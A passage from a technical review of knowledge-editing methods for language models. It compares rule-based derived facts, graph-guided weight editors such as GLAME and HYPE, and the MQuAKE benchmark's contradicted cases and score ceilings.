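| PokeMQA | 66.18 → 73.41 | 47.42 → 52.38 | 32.05 → 63.61 | 13.81 → 37.72 |
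| TEMPLE-MQA | 75.08 → 80.73 | 53.12 → 58.03 | 37.29 → 65.21 | 33.56 → 54.68 |

The gains range from 21 to 33 points on RKE-EVAL and from about five to ten on MQuAKE. Cheng and colleagues don't analyse where the MQuAKE gains come from. Derived facts may help when a model's sub-question skips a hop, as with the First Lady. With LLaMA-2-7B and a full memory, MeLLo and PokeMQA gained about five points each on MQuAKE, but TEMPLE-MQA rose only from 41.33% to 42.17%. In the same setting on RKE-EVAL, TEMPLE-MQA rose from 14.19% to 27.70%.

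RULE-KE also helped three weight-editing methods: fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT. With the edits from one case, MEMIT's accuracy on RKE-EVAL rose from 15.14% to 29.07%, the 92% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. With all the edits, it rose from 0.54% to 0.95%, a relative gain of 76%, but the model still got about 99% of the questions wrong.

RKE-EVAL suits RULE-KE unusually well. Its 17 rules come from Wikidata, where RULE-KE also mines its rules, so RULE-KE probably has every rule the questions need. The results show that an editor benefits from derived facts when it has the right rules. They are much weaker evidence about questions whose rules nobody has mined.

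The gains were smaller when the edit concerned only a rule's second condition. For example, under one rule, the owner of a person's company is that person's boss. If Tom moves to Twitter, RULE-KE works forward from Twitter to its owner. If Twitter gets a new owner, RULE-KE has to work backward to the people employed there, but its prompt produces only one name, so everyone else at the company keeps the old boss. Cheng and colleagues found that such many-to-one relations caused most of the failures they examined. A merged graph could do better because an editor can follow edges backward and list every employee on record, though the graph would then have to store a derived fact for each of them.

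### Rules with exceptions

Some of the 17 rules are true by definition or nearly so, such as the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother. Others are only tendencies, such as the rules that people have the nationality of the country they were born in, that their native language is their country's official language, and that a father's wife is the mother of his children. The last rule is wrong when she is their stepmother.

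The birthplace rule would introduce an error into the Misery chain. Suppose the edit memory receives an edit that correctly changes Richard Dawkins's birthplace from Oxford to Nairobi. If the rule fires, RULE-KE will derive that Dawkins is Kenyan and store this as an edit. The editor will then answer the Misery question with Nairobi instead of Birmingham.

RKE-EVAL can't expose such errors because its reference answers follow the rules, so an editor that concludes that Dawkins is Kenyan gets full credit. The benchmark in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its rules are also mined with AMIE-3, this time from DBpedia, and a language model writes questions from them. In the leading example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and her husband's nationality is expected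 to change too. A model that leaves him British could well be right. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues report that weight editors did up to 24% worse on derived facts than on the edits themselves, but some of that gap may reflect doubtful rules. They did not test editors with an outside memory.

ChainEdit filters its rules by meaning as well as frequency. Dong and colleagues mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, phrased each as a sentence and had a language model rate it as true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain. They kept the roughly 180 rules with the top two ratings. To test the filter, they compared these rules with an equally large set chosen by frequency alone. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the filter raised logical generalization by seven points with one weight editor but by less than two with each of three others.

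ChainEdit writes its derived facts into the model's weights. Adding it to MEMIT on Llama-3-8B raised logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. An edit memory could use the same filtered rules. But rules that are usually true still have exceptions, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards rules that hold only under particular conditions. The birthplace rule might need such a condition, for example that the graph records no other citizenship.

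### Conflicts and a growing memory

Derived facts can also contradict deliberate edits. Suppose one edit names a First Lady who isn't the president's wife, as has happened when a president was unmarried and a relative took the role. A later edit to the president triggers the rule and produces a different First Lady. KEDKG overwrites older facts with newer ones, so under its scheme the derived fact, which is only a guess, would replace the deliberate edit. RULE-KE's format doesn't distinguish derived facts from deliberate edits. An editor could avoid this problem by labelling derived facts and letting them replace only other derived facts or facts from the base graph.

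At the threshold of 0.8, the facts RULE-KE derived also increased the number of stored edits about 3.9 times. Cheng and colleagues found that a lower threshold added so many facts that retrieval suffered, while a higher one did more damage by leaving out useful rules. Accuracy also fell slightly on questions that no edit affected, which they attribute to the extra entries in memory. Memory-based editors with RULE-KE took four times as long to run with all the edits as with one case, whereas without RULE-KE their processing time hardly changed.

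Organising the memory by subject limits the crowding. With RULE-KE and GPT-3.5, MeLLo lost 30 points on RKE-EVAL as the memory filled, while TEMPLE-MQA, which compares only edits about the current subject, lost less than 11.

The number of edits would grow faster if derived facts triggered further rules. RULE-KE, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, starts only from the original edits. It could derive from Anna's new mother that David is her brother, but it would not then derive that David's son is her nephew. Repeating the procedure would add such facts, along with the errors of every rule in the sequence. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands.

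### Withdrawing derived facts

When someone reverses an edit, the editor should also remove every fact it derived from that edit. Cheng and colleagues describe no step for this, and RULE-KE doesn't record which edits its stored facts came from. Suppose the Einstein edit was a mistake and the next edit names an unmarried president. Since the new president has no wife, the rule derives no new First Lady, and Elsa Einstein remains in that role. An outdated fact can also remain without a reversal. If a later edit gives Einstein a different wife, RULE-KE has to work backward from the marriage to the country he heads, which it often fails to do.

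OneEdit goes further by undoing an earlier edit when a new one contradicts it, but its published procedure doesn't cover every reverse triple. Zhang and colleagues use the example of Ivana Trump, who divorced Donald Trump and later married Riccardo Mazzucchelli. The graph starts with (Donald Trump, wife, Ivana Trump) and (Ivana Trump, husband, Donald Trump). The new marriage replaces the second triple with (Ivana Trump, husband, Riccardo Mazzucchelli) and adds its reverse, (Riccardo Mazzucchelli, wife, Ivana Trump). Read literally, the procedure removes only triples with the same subject and relation as a new one, so (Donald Trump, wife, Ivana Trump) stays in the graph. Zhang and colleagues present this as the kind of inconsistency that OneEdit resolves, but to resolve it, OneEdit would also have to delete the reverse of each triple it replaces.

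A dependable way to withdraw derived facts is to record what each one rests on. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, do this for claims in long conversations with a language model. Their system keeps a map in which $\mathrm{Dep}(d)$ is the set of records that support claim $d$. If someone withdraws a record $e$, the system finds the affected claims by repeating

$$
X_0 = \{d : e \in \mathrm{Dep}(d)\}, \qquad
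X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \{d : \mathrm{Dep}(d) \cap X_k \neq \varnothing\}
$$

until the set stops growing. The first set contains the claims that rest directly on $e$, and each later one adds the claims that rest on those. He and colleagues prove that the result contains exactly the claims with a recorded chain of support leading back to $e$. The search took less than a microsecond in a conversation of 2,000 turns. They note that two well-known memory systems for language models, Mem0 and Zep, update facts but don't record such dependencies.

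An edit memory could easily use this scheme, because a rule-based editor can record the edit and the other facts it uses in each derivation. The entry for Elsa Einstein as First Lady would list the edit to the head of state and the fact about his wife, and withdrawing either would flag the entry. If the editor has derived a fact twice, or someone has also entered it directly, the editor should keep a separate entry for each source. Otherwise, withdrawing one source would remove a fact that another still supports.

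An editor could instead store no derived facts and apply the rules when a question arrives. GMeLLo, for example, could replace "First Lady" in its relation chain with "head of state" followed by "spouse", then query the edited graph. The answer would always reflect the current edits, so the editor would have no derived facts to withdraw and its memory would not grow. But for every question, it would need to choose between a stored edge and the rule. It should use the rule for Anna's sibling, because an edit has changed one of the rule's conditions. For Dawkins's citizenship, it should keep the stored edge even if an edit has changed his birthplace.

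## Using a graph to change the model's weights

RULE-KE works out some of an edit's consequences in advance and stores them as further edits. GLAME and HYPE also use a graph when an edit arrives, but they write the result into the language model's weights. The model then answers questions without an edit memory.

### The weight edit underneath

Both editors build on ROME, which treats part of one layer as a table of keys and values. When GPT-J reads the name "Misery", the layer produces a vector $k_*$, the key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns it into another vector, the value, from which later layers recall facts about the novel. ROME looks for a value $m_*$ that makes the model continue "The author of Misery is" with "Richard Dawkins". It then changes the matrix to

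$$
\hat W = W + \frac{(m_* - W k_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.
$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $m_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text and shapes the change so that other keys keep nearly the same values.

Such an edit has its own version of the indirect-dependence failure. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tested GPT-J on two-hop questions after ROME had changed its layer 5. The model answered 28.3% correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 3.9% when it was the second. Earlier research suggests that a model works out the bridge entity in its early layers and looks up the next fact in later ones, so by the time it has the bridge entity, it may already have passed the layer that holds the edit. In the Misery question, the edit to the British capital is at the third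 hop, so the model would have to get from Misery to the United Kingdom within its first few layers to use the edit.

The model had to answer these questions immediately. If a model writes out its steps instead, the name of each bridge entity becomes new input and passes through every layer again.

Edits to the first hop have a different weakness. They can make the new object so prominent that the model gives this intermediate answer and stops. When the researchers ruled out that answer, GPT-J got more questions right. Of all the questions it then got right, the intermediate answer had been blocking about 30%, compared with 3% in the unedited model.

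### How GLAME uses the graph

GLAME comes from Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing*. It keeps ROME's formula and changes how the editor finds the value $m_*$:

1. **Collecting facts.** GLAME finds the new object in Wikidata and takes up to 40 of its outgoing edges for GPT-J, or 20 for the smaller GPT-2 XL. It prefers relations that are rare in the dataset, since these tend to be more specific. For the Misery edit, the resulting subgraph could run from Misery to Dawkins and on to the United Kingdom.
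2. **Turning names into vectors.** The language model reads each entity name and relation label separately. GLAME takes the vector for the last token from an early layer.
3. **Encoding the subgraph.** A graph neural network passes information along the edges, so that the vector for Misery absorbs information about Dawkins and his neighbours.
4. **Computing the edit.** GLAME adds the resulting vector to the layer's existing value for Misery, which gives $m_*$, and puts $m_*$ into ROME's formula.

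In the third step, each layer of the graph network updates the vector $z_s$ of a node $s$ by

$$
z_s^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{o \in N_s} W_1\,(z_o^{l} + z_r) + W_2\, z_s^{l}\Big),
$$

where $N_s$ contains the neighbours of $s$, $z_r$ is the vector of the connecting relation, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights to learn. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such layers bring in information from two edges away. That was also the best depth for the subgraph, since a third step seemed to add more noise than help.

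For each edit, GLAME trains the graph network while the language model stays frozen. The network's output must make the model predict "Richard Dawkins" and leave its continuations of "Misery is a" nearly unchanged. An edit to GPT-J takes about seven seconds once the subgraph is ready, compared with five for ROME. Only the changed weight matrix has to be kept, so GPT-J answers questions as usual, without the graph or the graph network.

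Neither training goal measures whether the model can use the neighbouring facts, so the network isn't directly trained to help the model get from Misery to "the United Kingdom". When editing GPT-J, the network has tens of millions of adjustable weights, probably enough to find a vector that produces "Richard Dawkins" whatever the subgraph contains. Any benefit on multi-hop questions has to come indirectly, from starting with vectors that carry some information about the facts linked to Dawkins.

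A more direct approach is to write the neighbouring facts into the weights as extra edits. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ROME, using statements such as "Spike Hughes originates from Washington, capital of United States of America". This damaged the original edits. The share of single facts for which GPT-J preferred the new object fell from 100% to 68.9%.

*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) had more success with differently worded statements. After an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, K-Edit looks up his wife in the graph and adds the edit "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty". This statement leaves out the bridge entity, Sunak. K-Edit attaches it to the word "Minister" instead of "Kingdom". It writes its edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert thousands of edits at once. GPT-J's accuracy on the 3,000 MQuAKE cases rose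 from 8.1% with MEMIT alone to 14.5%. Accuracy was still 11.5% when the extra edits excluded the facts that the questions test, so about half of the gain didn't depend on inserting the right fact. However, when the model wrote out its reasoning, K-Edit scored 17.0% and plain ROME 18.1%.

### GLAME's results

Zhang and colleagues report these scores on the 3,000 MQuAKE cases, in per cent.

| Model and editor | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Average |
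|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.80 | 23.60 | 11.10 | 16.83 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 35.77 | 33.03 | 13.57 | 27.46 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 42.80 | 38.37 | 18.27 | 33.15 |
| GPT-J, GLAME | 44.13 | 39.87 | 21.33 | 35.11 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 25.13 | 23.30 | 15.43 | 21.29 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 35.87 | 27.70 | 16.00 | 26.52 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 39.80 | 31.07 | 18.23 | 29.70 |
| GPT-2 XL, GLAME | 41.83 | 32.10 | 20.50 | 31.48 |

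GLAME leads ROME by about two points on average with either model. With GPT-J, its largest lead is three points, on four-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues credit this to the associated facts in the subgraph, but the subgraph extends only two edges from the edited subject, so it can't contain most of a four-hop chain.

These percentages use a different measure from M-Acc. Zhang and colleagues count a question as correct if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write something else. An unedited model can therefore score 17% or 21% on invented facts. GPT-2 XL probably starts higher than GPT-J because it learned fewer of the old answers in training. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, but even after GLAME's edits, GPT-J gave the old answer the higher probability on almost two-thirds of the questions.

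Another test, CounterFactPlus, is more demanding because the answer has to appear in the text the model writes. It has 1,031 edits, with questions that mostly require one further fact. GPT-J scored 33.0% with GLAME and 29.7% with ROME. In one case, the edit moves the origin of association football to Sweden, and the question asks for a famous player from that country. The model named Zlatan Ibrahimovic with GLAME but answered "Sweden" with ROME, an example of the tendency to stop at the intermediate answer.

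Zhang and colleagues also replaced the graph encoder with two simpler ones on this test. One that ignored the graph's structure scored 30.5%, and one that used the edges but not their relation labels scored 30.2%. Both scores are within a point of ROME's, so nearly all of the full encoder's small gain over ROME depended on the labels. Filling the subgraph with an unrelated entity's neighbours would show whether the facts themselves matter.

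The subgraphs in these experiments excluded the answers to the test questions, which was a fair way to check that GLAME hadn't memorised them. In practice, an editor would leave those facts in, and GLAME might then do better.

### Why HYPE uses hyperbolic space

*Lifelong Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (Atri, Alaa and Hartvigsen, 2025) also uses a graph to guide weight edits, but its editor, HYPE, represents the entities and relations of a Wikidata graph as points in hyperbolic space.

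Hyperbolic space suits hierarchies because it has room for levels that grow exponentially. If each continent had ten countries, each country ten regions and each region ten towns, every level would have ten times as many members as the one above. If these levels were drawn as rings around a centre on a flat sheet, each ring's circumference would grow only in proportion to its radius, so the outer levels would become crowded and towns from different countries would end up side by side. In a hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius $r$ has a circumference of $2\pi \sinh r$, which grows exponentially. At a radius of 10, this is about 69,000, compared with 63 on the flat sheet. Each branch therefore has its own space, and Atri and colleagues expect this to stop an edit to a parent concept from disturbing the concepts below it.

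The argument suits relations such as "continent" or "located in". It applies less clearly to relations such as "author", "spouse" and "head of state", which don't arrange entities in a tree.

HYPE first encodes the graph with an ordinary graph neural network and then moves each vector $v$ into a ball of radius 1, a standard model of hyperbolic space:

$$
v_{\text{hyp}} = \tanh(\lVert v\rVert)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.
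$$

This keeps the vector's direction and shortens it to a length of less than 1. It can't create a hierarchy by itself, because a parent ends up nearer the centre than its children only if its original vector was shorter.

### How HYPE computes and stabilises the update

A graph network working on these points supplies two vectors, whose product gives a change $\Delta$ to the weights in the manner of ROME. HYPE then reduces the parts of $\Delta$ where the training signal is weak. Instead of adding the rest to the old weights $w$ in the usual way, it uses Möbius addition, the hyperbolic counterpart of adding vectors:

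$$
w \oplus \Delta = \frac{(1 + 2\langle w,\Delta\rangle + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2)\,w + (1-\lVert w\rVert^2)\,\Delta}{1 + 2\langle w,\Delta\rangle + \lVert w\rVert^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.
$$

For single numbers, this simplifies to $(w+\Delta)/(1+w\Delta)$. A change of 0.5 moves a weight from 0 to 0.5, but moves a weight of 0.9 only to about 0.97. The result approaches the edge of the ball without crossing it. As a safeguard, HYPE scales back any weights that end up outside. It also resets the graph network after every edit so that what it learned from earlier edits doesn't carry over.

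The published formula can't be the whole procedure, because it works only if $w$ is already inside the ball, and nothing in GPT-J's training keeps its weight vectors shorter than 1. For a vector of length 2 and a small change, the formula gives roughly $w - 3\Delta$, which pushes the model away from the new fact. Atri and colleagues describe scaling the weights only after the addition, so their code presumably handles longer vectors in some other way. The geometric argument also has a gap. The hierarchy is in the positions of the graph's entities, but Möbius addition acts on the weights of a language model that was trained without any such arrangement.

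On the same 3,000 cases, HYPE averaged 36.51% with GPT-J, compared with 26.33% for ROME. HYPE scored 46.68% on two-hop questions and 39.73% on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, it scored 23.13% and ROME scored 17.33%. With GPT-2 XL, HYPE averaged 33.41% and ROME averaged 28.51%. The measure again compares the probabilities of the new and old answers.

The graph accounts for a small part of this lead. With GPT-J, removing the hyperbolic graph lowered the average to 33.89%, and replacing Möbius addition lowered it to 31.49%. Removing the graph, Möbius addition and the stabilising steps together lowered it to 28.23%.

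Some of the paper's analysis of these edits is unreliable. One edit changes the headquarters of the British Railways Board from London to Prague, and the output lists 0.0000877 for Prague and 12.56 for London. These numbers look like negative log-probabilities, for which lower means more likely. If so, the model was almost certain of Prague. Atri and colleagues instead read them as probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and conclude that the model had little confidence in the new fact.

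### Scores that can't be compared

HYPE's average is 1.4 points above GLAME's, but this doesn't show that HYPE is the better editor, because Atri and colleagues didn't test GLAME and the two papers report different results for ROME.

| Scores with GPT-J, per cent | What counts as correct | ROME | Editor that uses a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | new answer more probable than old | 33.15 | GLAME, 35.11 |
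| Atri and colleagues | new answer more probable than old | 26.33 | HYPE, 36.51 |
| Markowitz and colleagues | model gives the right answer | 7.6 | K-Edit, 14.5 |

The first two papers report scores for ROME that differ by almost seven points, although they use the same model, the same number of cases and apparently the same measure. HYPE leads ROME by ten points in its own paper, but would lead by just over three using ROME's score from the GLAME paper. The third row repeats ROME's low score from the original MQuAKE evaluation, in which the model had to produce the answer.

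Atri and colleagues also list a score of 24.51% for RAE with GPT-J. Shi and colleagues reported 69.3% for RAE with the same model, so the lower figure is poor evidence that weight editing outperforms retrieval from a graph. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives a score of 8.50% for AlphaEdit, a newer weight editor, on GPT-2 Large. That is far below HYPE's score on GPT-2 XL, but it measures multi-hop accuracy on a different model.

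### What changes when nothing is retrieved

A model edited by GLAME or HYPE doesn't need sub-questions, a gate or entity linking to answer a question, so errors in those steps can't occur. GLAME does have to link one name, the new object, to Wikidata when it makes the edit. The tests skipped this step because MQuAKE supplies the object's Wikidata ID. If Wikidata records little about the object, the subgraph adds little.

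The drawback is that the weight change reflects the neighbourhood as it was at the time of the edit. Suppose GLAME changes the author of Misery to Dawkins, using a subgraph that reaches one step further than usual, from Dawkins to the United Kingdom to London. If a later edit makes Birmingham the capital, the weight change for Misery is still based on a subgraph that contains London. RAE would follow the new edge. GLAME would have to recompute the Misery edit, and it would need a record of which facts each edit had used to detect this. Even if both edits arrived together, GLAME would take its subgraph from unedited Wikidata. Taking the subgraph from a graph that merges the edits into Wikidata would fix that part of the problem.

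With GLAME's usual settings, the subgraph for Misery stops at the United Kingdom, and the capital edit is a separate change to the weights under a different key. No path joins the two edits, so the model has to combine them while it processes the question. ROME scored only 3.9% at this step when the second hop was edited. Those experiments changed one hop at a time, so they don't measure how well two edits work together. Many MQuAKE cases contain several edits, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Atri and colleagues break down their scores by the number of edits.

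Making many edits may cause further problems because they all change the same weights. Markowitz and colleagues cite figures for GPT-J in which ROME succeeded on 99.9% of single edits but on only 68.2% when it made 1,000. MEMIT stayed at 99.7%, but GLAME and HYPE both take their update from ROME. HYPE's paper has "lifelong" editing in its title, but each of its sample outputs records a single edit. An editor that stores its edits in a graph can add thousands of edges without changing existing ones, though finding the right one may become harder.

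Withdrawing an edit is also more difficult. A graph editor restores the old edge. A weight editor could keep each change $\Delta$ and subtract it later, which needs only about 20,000 numbers per edit for GPT-J because ROME's change is a product of two vectors. But ROME computes each edit for the weights as they are at that moment. If edit 2 came after edit 1, the full set of changes gives the right value $m_2$ for the key $k_2$. Subtracting the first change leaves

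$$
(\hat W - \Delta_1)\,k_2 = m_2 - \Delta_1 k_2 .
$$

The error $\Delta_1 k_2$ is small if the two subjects have very different keys and larger if the keys are similar, as they might be for two novels by the same author. Undoing an edit is even harder in HYPE, because under Möbius addition, adding $-\Delta$ afterwards doesn't generally restore the old weights. The safest way to withdraw an edit from either system is to go back to a copy of the model saved before that edit and redo all the later ones.

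## What benchmark scores show about the value of the graph

Nearly all the evidence for graph memories comes from MQuAKE, and the faults in its usual version lower some editors' scores more than others'. The most serious fault is that an edit from one case can contradict the expected answer to another, as in the Peter Green example.

### Answers that other edits contradict

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that 998 of the 3,000 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K have a wrong expected answer once all the edits are in memory. For example, one question asks who created the official language of the city where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked, and another asks the same about the city where the company Housemarque has its headquarters. Both chains pass through Helsinki, and each case has one edit.

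| Hop | Vanhanen, expected | Housemarque, expected | Housemarque, with both edits in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Helsinki | Helsinki | Helsinki |
| Official language | Black Speech (edit) | Finnish | Black Speech (edit) |
| Creator of the language | J. R. R. Tolkien | William Shakespeare (edit) | J. R. R. Tolkien |

An editor that applies both edits answers "Tolkien" to the Housemarque question and is marked wrong. The answer scored as correct is "Shakespeare", which an editor reaches only if it misses the edit to Helsinki's language.

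Removing the 998 cases left MQuAKE-2002, the conflict-free subset on which Liu and colleagues tested IRAKE. This subset is also easier. Its chains average 2.7 hops instead of 3.0 and 2.2 edits instead of 2.0, so the number of unedited facts per chain falls from about 1.0 to 0.5. The number falls because another case's edit can only break a hop that the case itself leaves unedited. Supplying unedited facts from a graph can therefore help less on MQuAKE-2002, and it can't help on MQuAKE-Hard, where all four facts in every chain are edits.

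DeepEdit is also the name of an editor with a flat memory. The language model writes a reasoning step, and the editor retrieves the edits most similar to it. The model then checks whether each candidate step is new, follows from the previous step, agrees with the edits and is relevant to the question. DeepEdit continues from the best candidate, preferring retrieved edits over the model's own step.

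With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and all edits in memory, DeepEdit scored 38.0% on the full set (1,140 of 3,000) and 53.7% on MQuAKE-2002 (1,075 of 2,002). If it did equally well on the sound cases in both tests, it was marked correct on only about 65 of the 998 broken cases, or 7%. The same calculation for CHECK with Vicuna gives 15%, though CHECK had three phrasings to try and DeepEdit only one. Both estimates may be slightly low, because the smaller set also has a smaller memory to search.

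### The fuller audit

In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Zhong and colleagues found five kinds of error, two of which depend on how many cases are in memory. These are their counts for MQuAKE-CF-3K.

| Cases in memory | Edited cases that another case's edit contradicts | Unedited cases that an edit contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2,999 |
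| 100 | 14 of 100 | 2,013 of 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 265 of 1,000 | 1,772 of 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 619 of 2,000 | 910 of 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 998 of 3,000 | none left |

The last column matters only if researchers also test cases whose edits are not in memory and expect the old answers. Most papers don't do this, but Zhong and colleagues argue that they should, because an editor that handles new facts well may still wrongly change answers that no edit affects. Their figure of up to 76% corrupt cases comes from this stricter test on MQuAKE-T. Under the usual test, they found only one MQuAKE-T case that another case's edit contradicts.

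The other three kinds of error are present at every batch size:

- **Missing information.** In 672 cases, all three phrasings leave out part of the chain. One chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions simply ask for Mohler's religion.
- **Directly conflicting edits.** One case makes Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang, and two others make it Fiat.
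- **Duplicates.** Four cases are copies of others.

The count of 672 is approximate. Zhong and colleagues flagged a question if it contained none of the listed synonyms for one of its relations, so they could also have flagged complete questions that were worded unusually.

Because of the missing information, a graph editor that parses the Mohler question correctly will look for a "religion" edge at his own node. It can reach the expected answer only by going through his employer, a step the question doesn't ask for.

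The September 2024 revision of the benchmark removed the contradictions between edited cases. It still has 633 questions with missing information, and it is easier on average because it has 729 four-hop cases instead of 1,000.

Zhong and colleagues made a more thorough repair. They had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, rewrite all the questions, then removed the duplicates and reconciled the Mustang edits. They handled the contradictions by changing the memory for each question. Before an editor answers the Housemarque question, their program hides the edit to Helsinki's language and leaves the thousands of others in place. This hides at most four edits for a four-hop question.

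This masking keeps all 3,000 cases and most of the difficulty of searching a large memory. But it requires knowing the right chain in advance, which a deployed editor can't do. It also doesn't help weight editors, because their changes stay in place from one question to the next. For weight editors, Zhong and colleagues selected 6,334 cases whose edits don't contradict each other from the larger counterfactual set.

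### A simple graph walk

The same paper introduces GWalk, a deliberately simple editor that keeps only edits in its graph and has no parts trained for the task:

1. It extracts the subject from the question and prompts the language model for the list of relations to follow.
2. An embedding model looks for a node similar enough to the subject, and then for an edge at that node similar enough to the first relation.
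3. The language model writes a sub-question from the subject and relation and answers it.
4. If step 2 found an edge, its object replaces the model's answer.
5. The answer becomes the next subject, and GWalk repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next relation.

The table shows accuracy on the edited cases of the repaired MQuAKE-CF-3K with Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Cases in memory | MeLLo | DeepEdit | GWalk |
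|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.0 | 5.0 | 65.0 |
| 1,000 | 23.9 | 6.3 | 68.4 |
| 3,000 | 23.1 | 5.4 | 66.7 |

GWalk's success is surprising because KEDKG's accuracy collapsed when a general embedding model replaced either of its trained detectors. GWalk may succeed because it compares a short relation such as "citizenship" with the label "country of citizenship", while KEDKG's detector compares a whole sub-question with a relation's label. Two short labels are probably easier to match by similarity.

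The results don't show clearly whether the repair changed the ranking of editors. In the DeepEdit paper, DeepEdit scored almost twice as high as MeLLo with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In the new tests, it scored lower than MeLLo with Qwen2.5-7B but higher with Llama-3.1-8B, at 9.5% to MeLLo's 2.5%. The ranking seems to depend on which model can follow which prompt. Zhong and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores to models that ignored the worked examples or produced irrelevant text. They name RAE among the editors they compared but list no score for it, so they don't rank the main graph editors against each other.

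With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 cases in memory, GWalk scored 36.1% on the original benchmark and 57.4% on the repaired one, while MeLLo stayed between 14% and 15%. These scores include unedited cases. The original's faults lowered GWalk's score more because GWalk finds more of the edits that lead away from the expected answers.

Removing contradictions doesn't fully explain GWalk's gain, however. With Llama-3.1-8B and all 3,000 cases in memory, repairing only the contradictions between edited cases raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 71.4%. With 100 cases in memory, the same repair raised it from 38% to 70%, or 32 more correct answers, although the audit found only 14 contradicted cases. With 1,000 cases, the repair added 326 correct answers, although only 265 cases were contradicted. Hiding contradictory edits can't fix more cases than had contradictions, so something else must have made the repaired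 runs easier. GWalk's scores of around 70% may be too high for the same reason.

It is also doubtful how much of GWalk's lead comes from the graph. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the memory held the edits from only one case, and the questions came from the other 2,999. GWalk answered 65.4% correctly and MeLLo 40.6%. With so few edits stored, the layout of the memory can't explain the 25-point lead. Much of it probably comes from GWalk's gate, which retrieves nothing if no node resembles the subject, whereas MeLLo relies on the model to reject irrelevant edits.

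One of the paper's examples shows the difference in a larger memory. The question is about the capital of the country where the film Premam originated. MeLLo retrieves an edit that gives Poland as the origin of Carnatic music, so its next question is about the capital of Poland. GWalk finds no node for Premam and keeps the model's correct answer, India. An editor using a flat list could also reject the Polish edit if it required the subjects to match. Like KEDKG, GWalk searches for a node again at each hop and never follows an edge from one edit to the next.

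### A ceiling of about 66.7%

On the original MQuAKE-CF-3K, an editor that applied every stored edit without error would miss the 998 contradicted cases. Its score would be

$$
\frac{3000 - 998}{3000} \approx 66.7\%.
$$

This is a strict limit for H-Acc, because at least one intermediate or final answer in each of those chains must differ from the expected one. It is approximate for M-Acc, because Zhong and colleagues flag a case when another case's edit changes one of its hops, even if the final answer stays the same. For instance, if an edit changed an actor's citizenship from India to Japan, the answer to a question about his country's continent would still be "Asia".

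The reported scores of three graph editors are close to or above this limit with all edits in memory. The next table shows how many of the 998 contradicted cases each editor must have answered as the benchmark expects to get its score, first if it answered all 2,002 sound cases correctly, and then if it answered 80% of them correctly.

| Editor and language model | M-Acc, per cent | Contradicted cases needed, if perfect on the rest | Contradicted cases needed, if 80% right on the rest |
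|---|---|---|---|
| GMeLLo, GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.4 | 0 | 390 |
| RAE, GPT-J | 69.3 | 77 | 477 |
| CAPE-KG, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 79.0 | 369 | 769 |

The calculation for RAE assumes that Shi and colleagues used the 3,000-case set. In the full set of 9,218 cases, 2,873 are contradicted, so the limit is 68.8%. RAE would still slightly exceed it.

The documented explanation for CAPE-KG's score is that the method isolates each case's edits in a separate overlay. The overlay for the Housemarque question doesn't contain the edit to Helsinki's language, so nothing contradicts the expected answer and the limit doesn't apply.

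The order in which an editor overwrites edits can't explain much, because it matters only when two edits give different objects for the same subject and relation. The audit found just three such cases. Only one edit concerns Helsinki's language, so KEDKG, which keeps the newest edit, would keep it in any order.

An editor can score above the limit by failing to retrieve an edit. If it misses the Helsinki edit, it will continue with Finnish and find the edit naming Shakespeare. The usual scoring makes this more likely, because only one of the three phrasings has to produce the miss. Extra phrasings make no difference to an editor that never misses an edit. If an otherwise perfect editor gave the expected answer in 7% to 15% of the contradicted cases, as DeepEdit and CHECK seem to have done, it would score between 69% and 72%.

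RAE's score falls in that range, but RAE makes other errors too. With GPT-J it retrieved the exact chain for only 54.0% of four-hop questions. If it got 80% of the sound cases right, it would have to get almost half of the contradicted ones right to reach its score. Its search should also find the Helsinki edit easily, because merging the edit into the graph deletes the edge to Finnish. The model might have restored some old facts from memory after pruning, or the graph might not have held every conflicting edit when RAE answered each question. It is unclear which happened.

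The limit is another reason to suspect that Chen and colleagues scored GMeLLo's graph answers without querying a fully edited graph. With a fully edited graph, GMeLLo could score 66.4% only by answering almost all the sound cases correctly or by getting many of the contradicted ones right by chance.

### Better search in a flat memory

Several recent editors leave the edits unlinked and instead improve one step of the process. Their progress suggests that the graph is not essential.

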